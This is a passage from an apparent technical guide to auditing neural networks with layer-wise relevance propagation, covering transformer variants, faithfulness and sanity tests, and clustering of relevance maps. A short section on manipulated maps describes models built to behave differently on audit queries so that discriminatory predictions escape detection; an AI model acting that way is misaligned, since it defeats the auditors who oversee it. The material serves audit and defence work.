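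To test this in a network, You and colleagues trained a small attention model without softmax on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Without softmax, the program can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same output. Both versions used the same weights and classified 85 per cent of the images correctly. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and almost none with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can be consistent between implementations and still disagree with leave-one-out.

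The experiment shows that the even split is a convention. It is not evidence that two ordinary implementations of the same vision transformer would produce different AttnLRP maps, because a standard transformer applies softmax between the two products, which prevents a program from regrouping them in this way.

The second objection concerns softmax. When all scores are equal, attention is uniform by default, yet LRP can still distribute relevance over the tokens as if they had contributed to the result. When scores are large but similar, the gradients of softmax may also poorly predict what happens when a token is removed.

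You et al. tested this with BERT, a twelve-layer language model, on short film-review sentences (SST) and full-length reviews (IMDB). The last two columns give the difference between the results of removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant words first, so higher is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
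|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on the short sentences, but the two methods are practically equal on the long reviews. Most of the gain on SST comes from the later layers. Bypassing softmax in the last six layers alone raises the correlation to 0.55, compared with only 0.29 for the first six.

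Leave-one-out is itself a questionable standard here. On the long reviews, its removal score is less than half that of either LRP method. A likely reason is that several words in a long review express the same opinion, a redundancy like that of the watermark in two corners. Masking words can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiments justify comparing both methods but do not establish which is more faithful. Achtibat and colleagues found a clear advantage for AttnLRP on film reviews with a different model, LLaMA 2. They argue that stopping relevance at softmax leaves the basic problem of non-linear attention unsolved. You and colleagues did not test a vision transformer. They suggest treating larger parts of an attention block as one unit, much as canonizers merge batch normalisation, but do not offer a working method.

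### DynamicLRP and missing activations

Zennit attaches its rules to modules, and LXT needs a patch for each family of models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for individual operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. Its software, DynamicLRP, reads the graph of operations that PyTorch records for the backward pass. New architectures mostly rearrange familiar operations, so they often need no new code.

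However, PyTorch stores only the numbers it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of a sum is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch doesn't store the terms, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP solves this with placeholders called promises. Suppose an addition has inputs of 3 and 1 and a relevance of 4:

1. At the addition, the software creates a promise that holds the relevance of 4 and an empty slot for each input.
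2. It follows both branches towards the image and records how to repeat each operation and how to pass relevance through it.
3. When a branch reaches an operation whose output is recoverable, the software repeats the recorded steps from there to reconstruct the missing input.
4. Once it has both inputs, it divides the relevance into 3 and 1 and sends the shares down the recorded paths.

Promises can be nested when a branch meets another addition. Skip connections can cause a deadlock, in which a branch needs a number that lies beyond an operation waiting for that same branch. The software then searches ahead for the number without passing on any relevance. It can save the search paths for later images, because they depend only on the architecture.

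Lee and Millan Arias illustrate the addition rule by dividing relevance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute values. For inputs of 3 and −2 and a relevance of 1, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.4, whereas Zennit's Norm rule gives them 3 and −2. Like the counterexample by Bach and colleagues, the absolute version treats an opposing input as supporting. An auditor who cares about negative evidence should check which version the software uses.

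The developers implemented rules for 47 operations and checked 15 models for images, text and audio. They report that the rules cover 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' graphs, or 99.92 per cent. The figures for the individual models add up to 600 fewer operations, but the percentage is the same. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 are in Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. Coverage means only that a rule exists, and the faithfulness tests included only four of the models.

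On images, the removal tests gave these results:

| Model and software | Area between curves | Images per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, LXT | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG-16, Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16, DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

DynamicLRP uses about two thirds more memory than the specialised packages, mainly because it keeps the entire graph. The searches are short. In ViT-B-16, 224 of 779 operations need a promise, but the search paths contain only 27 intermediate operations in total.

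For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias sent relevance only through the values and skipped softmax, as CP-LRP does. The equal scores are therefore evidence that the software can reproduce a specialised implementation, but not that its full AttnLRP rules work on images. They also don't make clear which images they used. The text lists ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but the table lists CIFAR-10.

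The test for text measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the answer that a question-answering model had chosen. The rate was 97.5 per cent for RoBERTa-large and 98.6 per cent for Flan-T5-large. The test suits these models because the answer is a passage of the input, but it reveals little about tasks where the evidence lies outside the answer.

### Support for vision transformers in practice

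Support is good for the original vision transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other patch and the number of tokens stays the same. Many newer vision transformers change this design. For example, Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, and EfficientViT replaces softmax with a calculation that needs less compute.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied a simple extension of AttnLRP to five such networks, using ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. The total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep inside the network or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still highlighted the right objects, so neither visual inspection nor a standard localisation test revealed the fault.

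The popular model library timm has its own versions of layer normalisation, so a patch for PyTorch's standard version can miss them. HiLRP, which builds on LXT, therefore stops with an error if any normalisation runs without a patch. It sorts a network's operations into four types, with one rule for each: linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. Merging image patches, for example, is a rearrangement followed by a linear map.

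HiLRP uses CP-LRP by default. In the developers' tests, CP-LRP retained 82% of the relevance and AttnLRP 29%. AttnLRP located objects better on the standard ViT-B, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. CP-LRP is therefore the better choice for an auditor who wants to add up relevance over a region.

On EfficientViT, the most relevant pixel in HiLRP's maps lay on the object in 97 per cent of images, compared with 55 per cent for competing methods. This is weak evidence of quality, because Nishankar and colleagues found that a fixed blob in the middle of the image also does extremely well on this test when objects are large and centred. HiLRP does not fully cover MobileViT. It appeared only in September 2026, so others have had little time to check it.

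In a standard vision transformer, some relevance never reaches the pixels because the model adds a position vector to each patch, and this vector receives a share of the relevance. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports that maps made only from these shares performed about as well as AttnLRP maps, and that they covered whole objects where AttnLRP highlighted a few patches. Position could matter in an audit, for instance when a watermark always appears in the same corner, so the relevance of the position vectors is worth saving with the pixel map.

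The gamma rule's parameter, γ, is harder to set in a transformer than in a convolutional network. Nishankar and colleagues use 0.25 for most layers and 0.05 for the convolutions in EfficientViT. Lee and Millan Arias use 0.001 in the linear layers of ViT-B-16 and 130 in its one convolution, while Binder and colleagues judged 1,000 appropriate for explaining SwinV2's prediction for an image. An auditor therefore has to test several values on the model being audited.

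For Torchvision's standard vision transformer, LXT with CP-LRP and the gamma rule is the best first choice. Its removal score on ViT-B-16 was almost as high as AttnLRP's, and it loses far less relevance on the way to the pixels. Running AttnLRP on a sample of images can show whether a pattern depends on how attention is treated. DynamicLRP is worth trying for architectures that LXT does not support, and HiLRP for networks with windows or merged patches. With any of these tools, the auditor should repeat the Zennit checks of class scores and total relevance, summing the relevance at the end of each block. In LXT and HiLRP, this relevance is the activations multiplied by their gradients. If the total suddenly drops to zero, the software has usually missed a normalisation layer.

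## Testing whether a relevance map reflects the model

A relevance map can conserve the class score in every layer and still assign the relevance to the wrong pixels. Looking at the heatmap rarely reveals this, because people judge a heatmap by what the model ought to use. For the horse classifier that relied on a tag, a wrong map that outlined the horse would look more convincing than a correct one that highlighted the tag. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) mention in *When Explanations Lie* that problems with attribution methods also went unnoticed because it is easy to blame the network when a heatmap looks unreasonable.

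### Pixel flipping

Pixel flipping removes parts of an image, from most to least relevant, and records the class score after each step. If the map ranks the parts correctly, the score should fall faster than when they are removed in random order.

Suppose a horse picture has a class score of 10, which is the sum of the contributions of four regions: 5 from the tag, 3 from the horse's head, 1 from the rider and 1 from the grass.

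| Order of removal | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map: tag, head, rider, grass | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Plausible map: head, rider, tag, grass | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Random, averaged over all orders | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Correct map reversed | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 6.4 |

A lower mean is better. The plausible map hardly does better than chance, though it would satisfy most viewers. The random order is a necessary control because the score eventually reaches zero in any order. The area between curves in the transformer comparisons corresponds to the gap between the first and last rows, which is 6.4 − 3.6 = 2.8 here.

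The following function removes patches of 16 by 16 pixels, using the variables from the VGG-16 example:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F
from torchvision.transforms.functional import gaussian_blur

def flip(model, image, relevance, label, fill, size=16):
    patches = F.avg_pool2d(relevance.sum(1, keepdim=True), size)
    order = patches.flatten().argsort(descending=True).tolist()
    image = image.clone()
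    with torch.no_grad():
        curve = [model(image)[0, label].item()]
        for number in order:
            row, col = divmod(number, patches.shape[-1])
            area = (..., slice(row * size, (row + 1) * size),
                    slice(col * size, (col + 1) * size))
            image[area] = fill[area]
            curve.append(model(image)[0, label].item())
    return curve

curve = flip(model, image, relevance, label, gaussian_blur(image, 31))
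```

Passing `torch.rand_like(relevance)` instead of `relevance` gives one random order, and the average of about twenty such curves is a usable control.

The curve depends only on the ranking of the regions. A map that gives the four regions 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 produces the same curve as one that gives them 5, 3, 1 and 1, although the first map greatly overstates the tag's relevance. An auditor who wants to add up relevance over regions should therefore also measure infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the average squared difference between the map's predicted fall in score and the actual fall. For the tag, the first map predicts a fall of 9 and the actual fall is 5, so the squared error is 16, compared with zero for the second map.

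#### What to put in place of the removed pixels

Photographs rarely contain black squares, so a model may react to the square itself. If covering irrelevant sky lowers the score by 3, a drop of 4 from covering the watermark is weak evidence that the watermark matters. The fill puts the image outside the training distribution, where training did not determine how the model should respond.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reduce the problem by taking each replacement patch from a blurred version of the same image. They replaced the 30 patches that had the highest average relevance in each of 1,000 ImageNet images and tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Several LRP variants and Guided Backprop did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

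Blurring removes texture but keeps colour, so it can hide the kind of artefact an auditor is looking for. Plain blue padding, for example, is still plain blue after blurring. If the model relies on the padding, blurring it leaves the score almost unchanged, and a correct map gets a poor result. For microscope images of tissue, Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, suggest blurring, filling the gap with neighbouring tissue or varying the colour, and advise against zeros and solid colours. An auditor should use at least two kinds of fill and check whether the same map scores best with both.

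Remove and retrain (ROAR) avoids unfamiliar images by training a new model on images without their most relevant pixels. If its accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the pixels were important. The test takes a lot of computation and is poor at detecting shortcuts. Once the tag is gone from every horse picture, the new model can learn to recognise horses by their shape and remain accurate, even though the old model relied on the tag. This can happen because ROAR measures how useful the removed pixels are to any model, rather than how much the audited model relied on them.

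### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Parameter randomisation replaces trained weights with random ones, either in one layer or in progressively more layers, and compares the maps before and after. Data randomisation trains a second model on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original. A map that stays the same in either test cannot show what the model learned.

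Researchers usually measure the change in the map with a rank correlation or with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes. Guided Backprop failed the test. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the 2018 code had kept Guided Backprop's maps identical when early layers changed, but they confirmed that the maps ignore the last layer.

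#### Why some rules ignore the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues, who did not help develop LRP, found the same fault in several LRP rules and explained it with matrices. The shares that a rule assigns in each layer form a matrix, and relevance is multiplied by each of these matrices in turn on its way to the pixels. Under the z-plus rule, no share is negative.

Take a network with two neurons in every layer. The first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second. The second neuron passes on 0.4 and 0.6. The table starts with all the relevance on one output neuron, then on the other:

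| Layers below the output | Explaining class 1 | Explaining class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.43 |

Each layer mixes the relevance further, and after four layers the two explanations are the same to two decimal places. The product of the matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one another. From then on, changing the explained class or the upper weights can only scale the map, and normalising the heatmap's colours hides the change in scale.

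Negative shares prevent this. If each neuron passes 2 to the neuron directly below it and −1 to the other, the two explanations after two layers are (5, −4) and (−4, 5). They are further apart, but the amounts also grow and cancel, which makes maps noisy.

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 validation images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. They explained the correct class and then a random one. For the affected methods, including z-plus, the two maps had an SSIM close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The researchers also started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured how closely the results aligned by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. All the modified rules except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference input) reached at least 0.99 in at least one network. Even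 alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 converged.

Composites only partly solve the problem. Sixt and colleagues combined LRP-0 in the dense layers with alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed which areas of the map were strong, but the fine structure within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the maps still converged. Such a composite can help locate a watermark in a corner, but its map is weak evidence about which lines of the watermark the model uses. The study did not include the gamma rule, but with a large γ it should behave much like z-plus.

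*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps differently, as representations of the input information that the model uses rather than scores for the inputs. If that is right, the maps could still help locate artefacts, but an auditor would have no reason to trust sums of relevance over regions.

#### The reply from LRP's developers

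Binder and colleagues, who include Lapuschkin, Montavon, Müller and Samek, argue that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. One of their objections concerns SSIM. For two maps A and B with an average of zero, it is

SSIM = (2 × cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. Let both variances be 1 and C be 0.01. If the maps before and after randomisation have a covariance of 0.5, SSIM is 1.01 / 2.01, or about 0.5. For two maps of pure noise the covariance is zero and SSIM is about 0.005, which counts as a much better result. A random number generator that ignores the model entirely would therefore come out on top, and noisy gradient maps gain from the same effect.

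The other objection is that randomising the upper layers changes the model less than one might think. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the output of ResNet-34. The class scores before and after remained strongly correlated, because the skip connection carried most of the signal past the random weights, so a faithful map should hardly change. Strong activations in the intact lower layers also tend to dominate the layers above them. Take two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations five times as strong as the other. If the strong group's random weights give it a positive total, the chance that the weak group outweighs it is about 6 per cent by the paper's formula.

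The result also depends on how the test is set up. According to Binder and colleagues, integrated gradients failed the 2018 test, which used absolute values, but passed when other researchers kept the signs. For *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld trained networks to recognise one of several objects in the same image, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed that version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the way the weights are randomised also affects the outcome.

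Hedström and colleagues responded to these criticisms with two revised tests. One averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise. The other randomises the whole model and checks whether the map becomes more complex, so it does not need to measure the similarity between two maps. Anders and colleagues list work on improving these tests among the research that used their software, so the revisions are not fully independent of their group either.

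The reply argues convincingly against using SSIM scores to rank methods, but Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a pass-or-fail check. The reply does not refute the matrix argument. Sixt and colleagues explained two classes of the same trained network without changing any weights, so intact skip connections cannot explain why the maps were nearly identical. Noise cannot explain it either, since it would make the maps less alike.

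This comparison is also the test that takes an auditor the least work. The auditor computes two maps per image, one for the predicted class and one for an unrelated class, and correlates their signed values. Some similarity is normal because classes share features such as fur. A correlation near 1 or −1 on most images means the maps mainly show where the network is active, and the auditor should change the propagation rules before going further.

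### Tasks with a known answer

A benchmark can test a map directly if its designers know which inputs matter. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes, so researchers can measure how much of the relevance falls on the object a question is about. This is stricter than using boxes around objects in photographs, because the background may also help identify the class. But a model can guess the answer or exploit a pattern in the questions, and then even a correct map may get a low score. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data and confirming that the model uses it before they test the maps.

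Higgs and colleagues took their reference from the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations from physics in three variables, where tiny changes in state can lead to very different outcomes. They trained a small ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how each input affects each output without using the network. They derived three references: the slope itself, the slope times the input, and the slope averaged along a path from a baseline. The second corresponds to gradient times input and LRP.

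They compared the methods at 500 points, with three inputs and three outputs at each. Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP using the epsilon rule and with the version that used gamma. Its correlation with the alpha-beta version (α = 1, β = 0) was only 0.68, even though that version used alpha-beta in just one layer and epsilon in the others. The sizes of the attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, excluding the alpha-beta version, and 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for a different kind of method. A method can therefore look very inaccurate simply because it was tested against the wrong reference.

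The reference for LRP uses the formula for gradient times input, so it favours rules close to LRP-0, which partly explains alpha-beta's poor result. The references also describe the physical system rather than the network, so a faithful map will differ from them if the network has learned something else.

Higgs and colleagues found signs of this. For six of the seven methods, agreement with the matching reference was worst in the stable regions of the system, where the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well without having learned the right relationships. The horse classifier's high test accuracy was similarly misleading. However, the system had only three inputs, far fewer than an image, and the study is still a preprint.

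### Manipulated maps

A small, deliberate change to an image can alter the relevance map almost completely while barely changing the prediction. Sarpong and Commey summarise work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) that demonstrates this for gradient-based methods on ReLU networks. The score of such a network is piecewise linear, made up of many flat pieces joined at edges. Crossing an edge barely changes the score, but the gradient jumps to a new value. Gradient times input is one of the affected methods, and LRP-0 gives the same maps as gradient times input in networks without biases. LRP composites may also be vulnerable.

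A model's owner can also design it to deceive an audit. Slack and colleagues trained a model that made discriminatory predictions on real data but looked harmless under LIME and SHAP, two methods that query a model with altered inputs. The model behaved differently on those inputs because they did not resemble real data. LRP does not need altered inputs, but pixel flipping does, so a model could in principle evade that test in the same way, although replacing the pixels with realistic content makes this harder.

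An external auditor therefore can't rely much on heatmaps supplied by the model's owner. The auditor has to compute the maps independently, which requires the weights, and should choose the images. To test how stable a map is, the auditor can add faint noise to the image and recompute the map. The largest change in the map within a chosen noise level is called max-sensitivity. A large value does not prove manipulation, since gradient maps of deep networks are often unstable anyway, and a small value does not rule it out.

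### Quantus and what to report

Quantus is a Python toolkit that automates many of these tests. It takes a model, a batch of images with their labels and the maps, and returns a score for each image. This saves the auditor from writing separate code for every metric and makes results easier to reproduce. Innani and colleagues list six categories of test for explanations:

| Category | What it tests |
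|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the score responds to changes as the map predicts, as in pixel flipping and infidelity |
| Robustness | Whether similar images get similar maps, as in max-sensitivity |
| Localisation | Whether relevance falls on a marked object |
| Complexity | Whether the map concentrates on a few features |
| Axiomatic | Whether the map has a required mathematical property, such as conservation |
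| Randomisation | Whether the map changes when the model does |

The auditor still has to choose the patch size and fill value, and should check whether a metric rescales the maps or discards their signs before scoring them. These settings can decide the result. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness metric was often ranked lowest by another. Running every metric and reporting only the most favourable one would therefore be misleading.

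Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. They wrote it for many kinds of method, so a few items need some adaptation for LRP:

| Item | Possible entry for an LRP audit |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | Weights, training data, class score before softmax |
| Features and display | Pixels summed over colour channels, signed values, limits of the colour scale |
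| Reference | Set implicitly by the rules; pixel bounds of the box rule |
| Meaning of a missing feature | Fill value and patch size in pixel flipping |
| Method of calculation | Rule and parameters for each layer, canonizers |
| Mathematical properties | Conservation apart from ε and biases; no implementation invariance |
| Approximation and randomness | Software versions, seeds for random controls |
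| Sanity checks | Correlation between maps for two classes; result of randomisation |
| Faithfulness and stability | Flipping curves with random controls; change under faint noise |
| Known weaknesses | For example, a large γ that behaves like z-plus |

For pathology, Innani and colleagues recommend reporting the propagation rules, testing faithfulness with ROAR or by removing or inserting regions, and using at least one gradient-based method and one perturbation-based method. LRP and occlusion would be a suitable pair.

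Two attribution methods will often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features and comparable baselines. If the disagreement remains, the report should describe it, because it may indicate redundant features or a fault in one of the methods.

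None of these tests has an accepted passing score. The insertion score, for example, measures how quickly the prediction rises as pixels are restored to a blurred image in order of relevance. Sarpong and Commey give an insertion score of 0.74 for a ResNet-50 in one of their examples. That could be a good result if restoring pixels in random order scores 0.4, but a poor one if it scores 0.7, so every such score should be reported with the score for random order.

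## Clustering relevance maps across a dataset

Once a sample of maps has passed these tests, the auditor can compute maps for a whole class and look for groups among them. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups maps whose relevance falls in similar places. It compares maps rather than images because a model may use different parts of two photographs that look alike. When Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that plays the Atari game Video Pinball, clustering its relevance maps separated phases of play much more clearly than clustering the game frames did.

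### The steps

1. Select one class, for example the roughly 1,300 training images of "sorrel" in ImageNet.
2. Compute a relevance map for that class from each image.
3. Add up the relevance within small square cells (pooling) and scale all maps to the same overall size (normalisation).
4. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, which gives a nearest-neighbour graph.
5. Write the graph as a matrix called the Laplacian.
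6. Compute the matrix's eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. They describe each map by a few numbers, its spectral embedding.
7. Run a clustering algorithm on these numbers.
8. Plot the maps as points in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP.

The auditor analyses one class at a time because clustering maps of horses and ships together would mostly separate the horses from the ships. The last step, the plot, is optional. Lapuschkin and colleagues use it to illustrate the clusters and do not count it as part of the analysis.

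### A worked example with six maps

Suppose a class has six images. Maps 1, 2 and 3 highlight a horse, and maps 4, 5 and 6 highlight a watermark. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of each map are the other two maps in its group, so the graph is two separate triangles.

In the 2026 paper, Anders and colleagues define the Laplacian as

L = D − A

The matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge links two maps and a 0 everywhere else. D lists the number of edges of each map along its diagonal. Now suppose that map 3 also gives some relevance to the watermark, so that an edge links it to map 4. The Laplacian is then

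```
 2  -1  -1   0   0   0
-1   2  -1   0   0   0
-1  -1   3  -1   0   0
 0   0  -1   3  -1  -1
 0   0   0  -1   2  -1
 0   0   0  -1  -1   2
```

An eigenvector of L is a list of six numbers, one for each map, that keeps its proportions when L multiplies it. The eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. If the squares of the six numbers add up to 1, the eigenvalue equals

Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², added up over all edges

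A small eigenvalue therefore means that linked maps have similar numbers. In the graph with two separate triangles, the auditor can give maps 1 to 3 the number 1 and maps 4 to 6 the number 0. No edge links maps with different numbers, so the eigenvalue is 0. Swapping the ones and zeros gives another eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

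With the extra edge, only one zero remains, and its eigenvector gives all six maps the same number. The next eigenvector is proportional to

1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1

Multiplying by L gives 2 × 1 − 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 for map 1, which is 0.44 times its original number. It scales the other five numbers by the same factor. The signs still separate the horse maps from the watermark maps, and map 3, which shows a little of both, lies closer to the middle.

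| Graph of the six maps | Eigenvalues | Position of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | After the second |
| One edge between the triangles | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | After the second |
| Three edges between the triangles, one for each map | 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | No clear gap |
| Edges between all pairs of maps | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | After the first |

The eigengap is a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next, and the number of eigenvalues before it suggests the number of clusters. Real classes rarely split into completely separate groups, so auditors look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, as in the second row. Large eigengaps in the aeroplane class led Lapuschkin and colleagues to discover the blue padding.

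Many programs use a normalised Laplacian, which accounts for the number of edges each map has. With one edge between the triangles, its eigenvalues begin with 0, 0.20 and 1.17. The gap still comes after the second eigenvalue, but an auditor cannot compare eigenvalues between programs that use different versions of the Laplacian.

### Pooling, scaling and distance

A relevance map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values. Summing the values in cells of 8 by 8 pixels leaves 784, which speeds up the analysis and makes faint, extended artefacts easier to find. In the earlier example of a strong eye pixel (100) and a faint watermark (2 per pixel), a cell entirely inside the watermark adds up to 128, more than the eye pixel. Taking the maximum in each cell would keep the eye 50 times as strong as the watermark.

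Pooling also makes the comparison less sensitive to small shifts. Suppose one map highlights only pixel column 10 and another only column 12. The highlights don't overlap, but pooling into cells eight pixels wide puts both in the cell that covers columns 8 to 15. A shift from column 7 to column 8 would still cross a cell boundary. Larger cells allow for larger shifts, but cells of 32 by 32 pixels leave only 49 values per map, and a tag may then share a cell with a hoof. Positive and negative relevance in the same cell can also cancel.

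The right cell size depends on the artefact's size, which the auditor does not know in advance. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) uses cells of 8 by 8 pixels to look for a watermark in ImageNet's "carton" class, and replaces negative values with zero after pooling. Removing negative values reduces noise but hides features that count against the class. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reduces brain scans and their relevance maps to a resolution of 2 millimetres in every direction. An auditor without a physical scale to go by should try at least two cell sizes.

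Normalisation prevents the class score from determining the clusters. A map with the values 20 and 10 shows the same pattern as one with the values 2 and 1, but the distance between them is about 20. Dividing each map by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, makes them identical. Dividing by the sum is riskier, because positive and negative relevance may nearly cancel and leave a divisor close to zero. Both methods remove information about strength, so a map with hardly any relevance counts as much as the others, and its noise may create a cluster.

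The distance between two maps is usually Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between their cells, so cells with extreme values have the most influence. Anders and colleagues mention SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests, as an alternative that compares the pattern of high and low values. But most pairs of noisy maps have an SSIM close to zero, so tiny differences decide which maps count as neighbours.

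### The number of neighbours

The number of neighbours, k, limits how small a cluster can be. If five images contain an artefact and k is 10, at least six of each map's neighbours come from outside the group, so the five maps cannot form a separate group, however similar they are. To find a group of n maps, the auditor therefore needs a k of at most n − 1. The third row of the table shows a case where k is too large. With k = 3, each of the six maps has one neighbour in the other triangle, and even if this adds only three edges, the gap after the second eigenvalue disappears.

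A very small k has the opposite effect. With k = 1, a large and fairly uniform class can break up into dozens of pairs and short chains, each adding a zero eigenvalue. For a class of 1,300 images, k = 10 could in principle isolate an artefact that occurs in 1 per cent of them, or 13 images. Repeating the analysis with k = 5 and k = 20 helps, since a group that appears at only one value of k may result from how the graph was built rather than from the data.

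Edges can also have weights. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a version in which the weight of an edge falls with the distance d between the two maps:

weight = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, the edge between two maps has a weight of 0.98 if they are 0.2 apart and 0.37 if they are 1.41 apart. An isolated map is still connected to its nearest neighbours, but they have less influence because they are far away. The auditor has to choose σ. If it is too large, all weights are close to 1, and if it is too small, nearly all are close to 0.

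### k-means or HDBSCAN

k-means divides the maps into a fixed number of clusters so that the squared distances to the cluster centres are as small as possible. (The k in its name is the number of clusters and has nothing to do with the number of neighbours.) It assigns every map to a cluster and tends to overlook small groups. Suppose that 100 ordinary maps are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on one axis, and that three maps with an artefact lie at 13. With two clusters, separating the three maps leaves a total squared distance of about 850. Cutting the ordinary maps in half and adding the three to the upper half leaves only about 300, so k-means prefers this division and the artefact remains hidden.

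The spectral embedding reduces the problem because it gives nearly the same coordinates to maps that have many edges among them. It doesn't remove the problem, so auditors usually run k-means with many settings. The example in the 2026 paper keeps 8 eigenvalues and runs k-means with every number of clusters from 2 to 20. With 8 eigenvalues, a gap can appear only after one of the first seven, so a class with more than seven groups needs more eigenvalues.

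HDBSCAN looks for regions where points are dense and determines the number of clusters itself. It labels maps in sparse regions as noise rather than forcing them into a cluster. This suits data with small, tight groups next to a large, varied one, a pattern artefacts often produce. But the user has to set a minimum cluster size, and with a minimum of five, an artefact that appears in only four images is labelled as noise. Auditors should therefore check the noise as well. Anders and colleagues offer both algorithms without comparing them, and running both on the same embedding takes little extra time.

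### Artefacts that change position

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it works best when an artefact is always in the same place. Suppose each of 50 maps has all its relevance in the single cell that contains a watermark. After normalisation, two maps with the watermark in the same cell have a distance of 0. If the cells differ, the distance is √2, whether they are neighbours or at opposite corners. If the watermark is in a different cell in every image, all 50 maps are equally far apart, and the distances don't show that the maps have a watermark in common. A less extreme case occurred with the horse tags, which fell into one cluster for portrait pictures and another for landscape pictures.

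Larger cells help only if the artefact moves a little. It is better to cluster the relevance of a hidden layer, where a channel often responds to one kind of feature. The auditor can add up each channel's relevance over all positions, so that a channel that detects watermarks contributes the same amount wherever the watermark is. Delzer and Bender also recommend deeper layers for features that overlap in the image, such as a background's texture and colour cast. A pixel heatmap highlights the same region for both. A later section covers clustering by learned concepts, which develops this idea.

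### What a t-SNE plot distorts

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) turns distances into probabilities that one map would pick another as its neighbour. It then moves points around in the plane until the probabilities there are as similar as possible to the original ones. The plot is good at showing which maps are close to each other, but several of its other features can mislead.

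The distance between two groups in a t-SNE plot means little. Once two relevance maps are too far apart to be neighbours, the probability t-SNE assigns to the pair is practically zero, whether the distance between them is 5 or 50. A very unusual group will therefore not necessarily appear farther out than a slightly unusual one.

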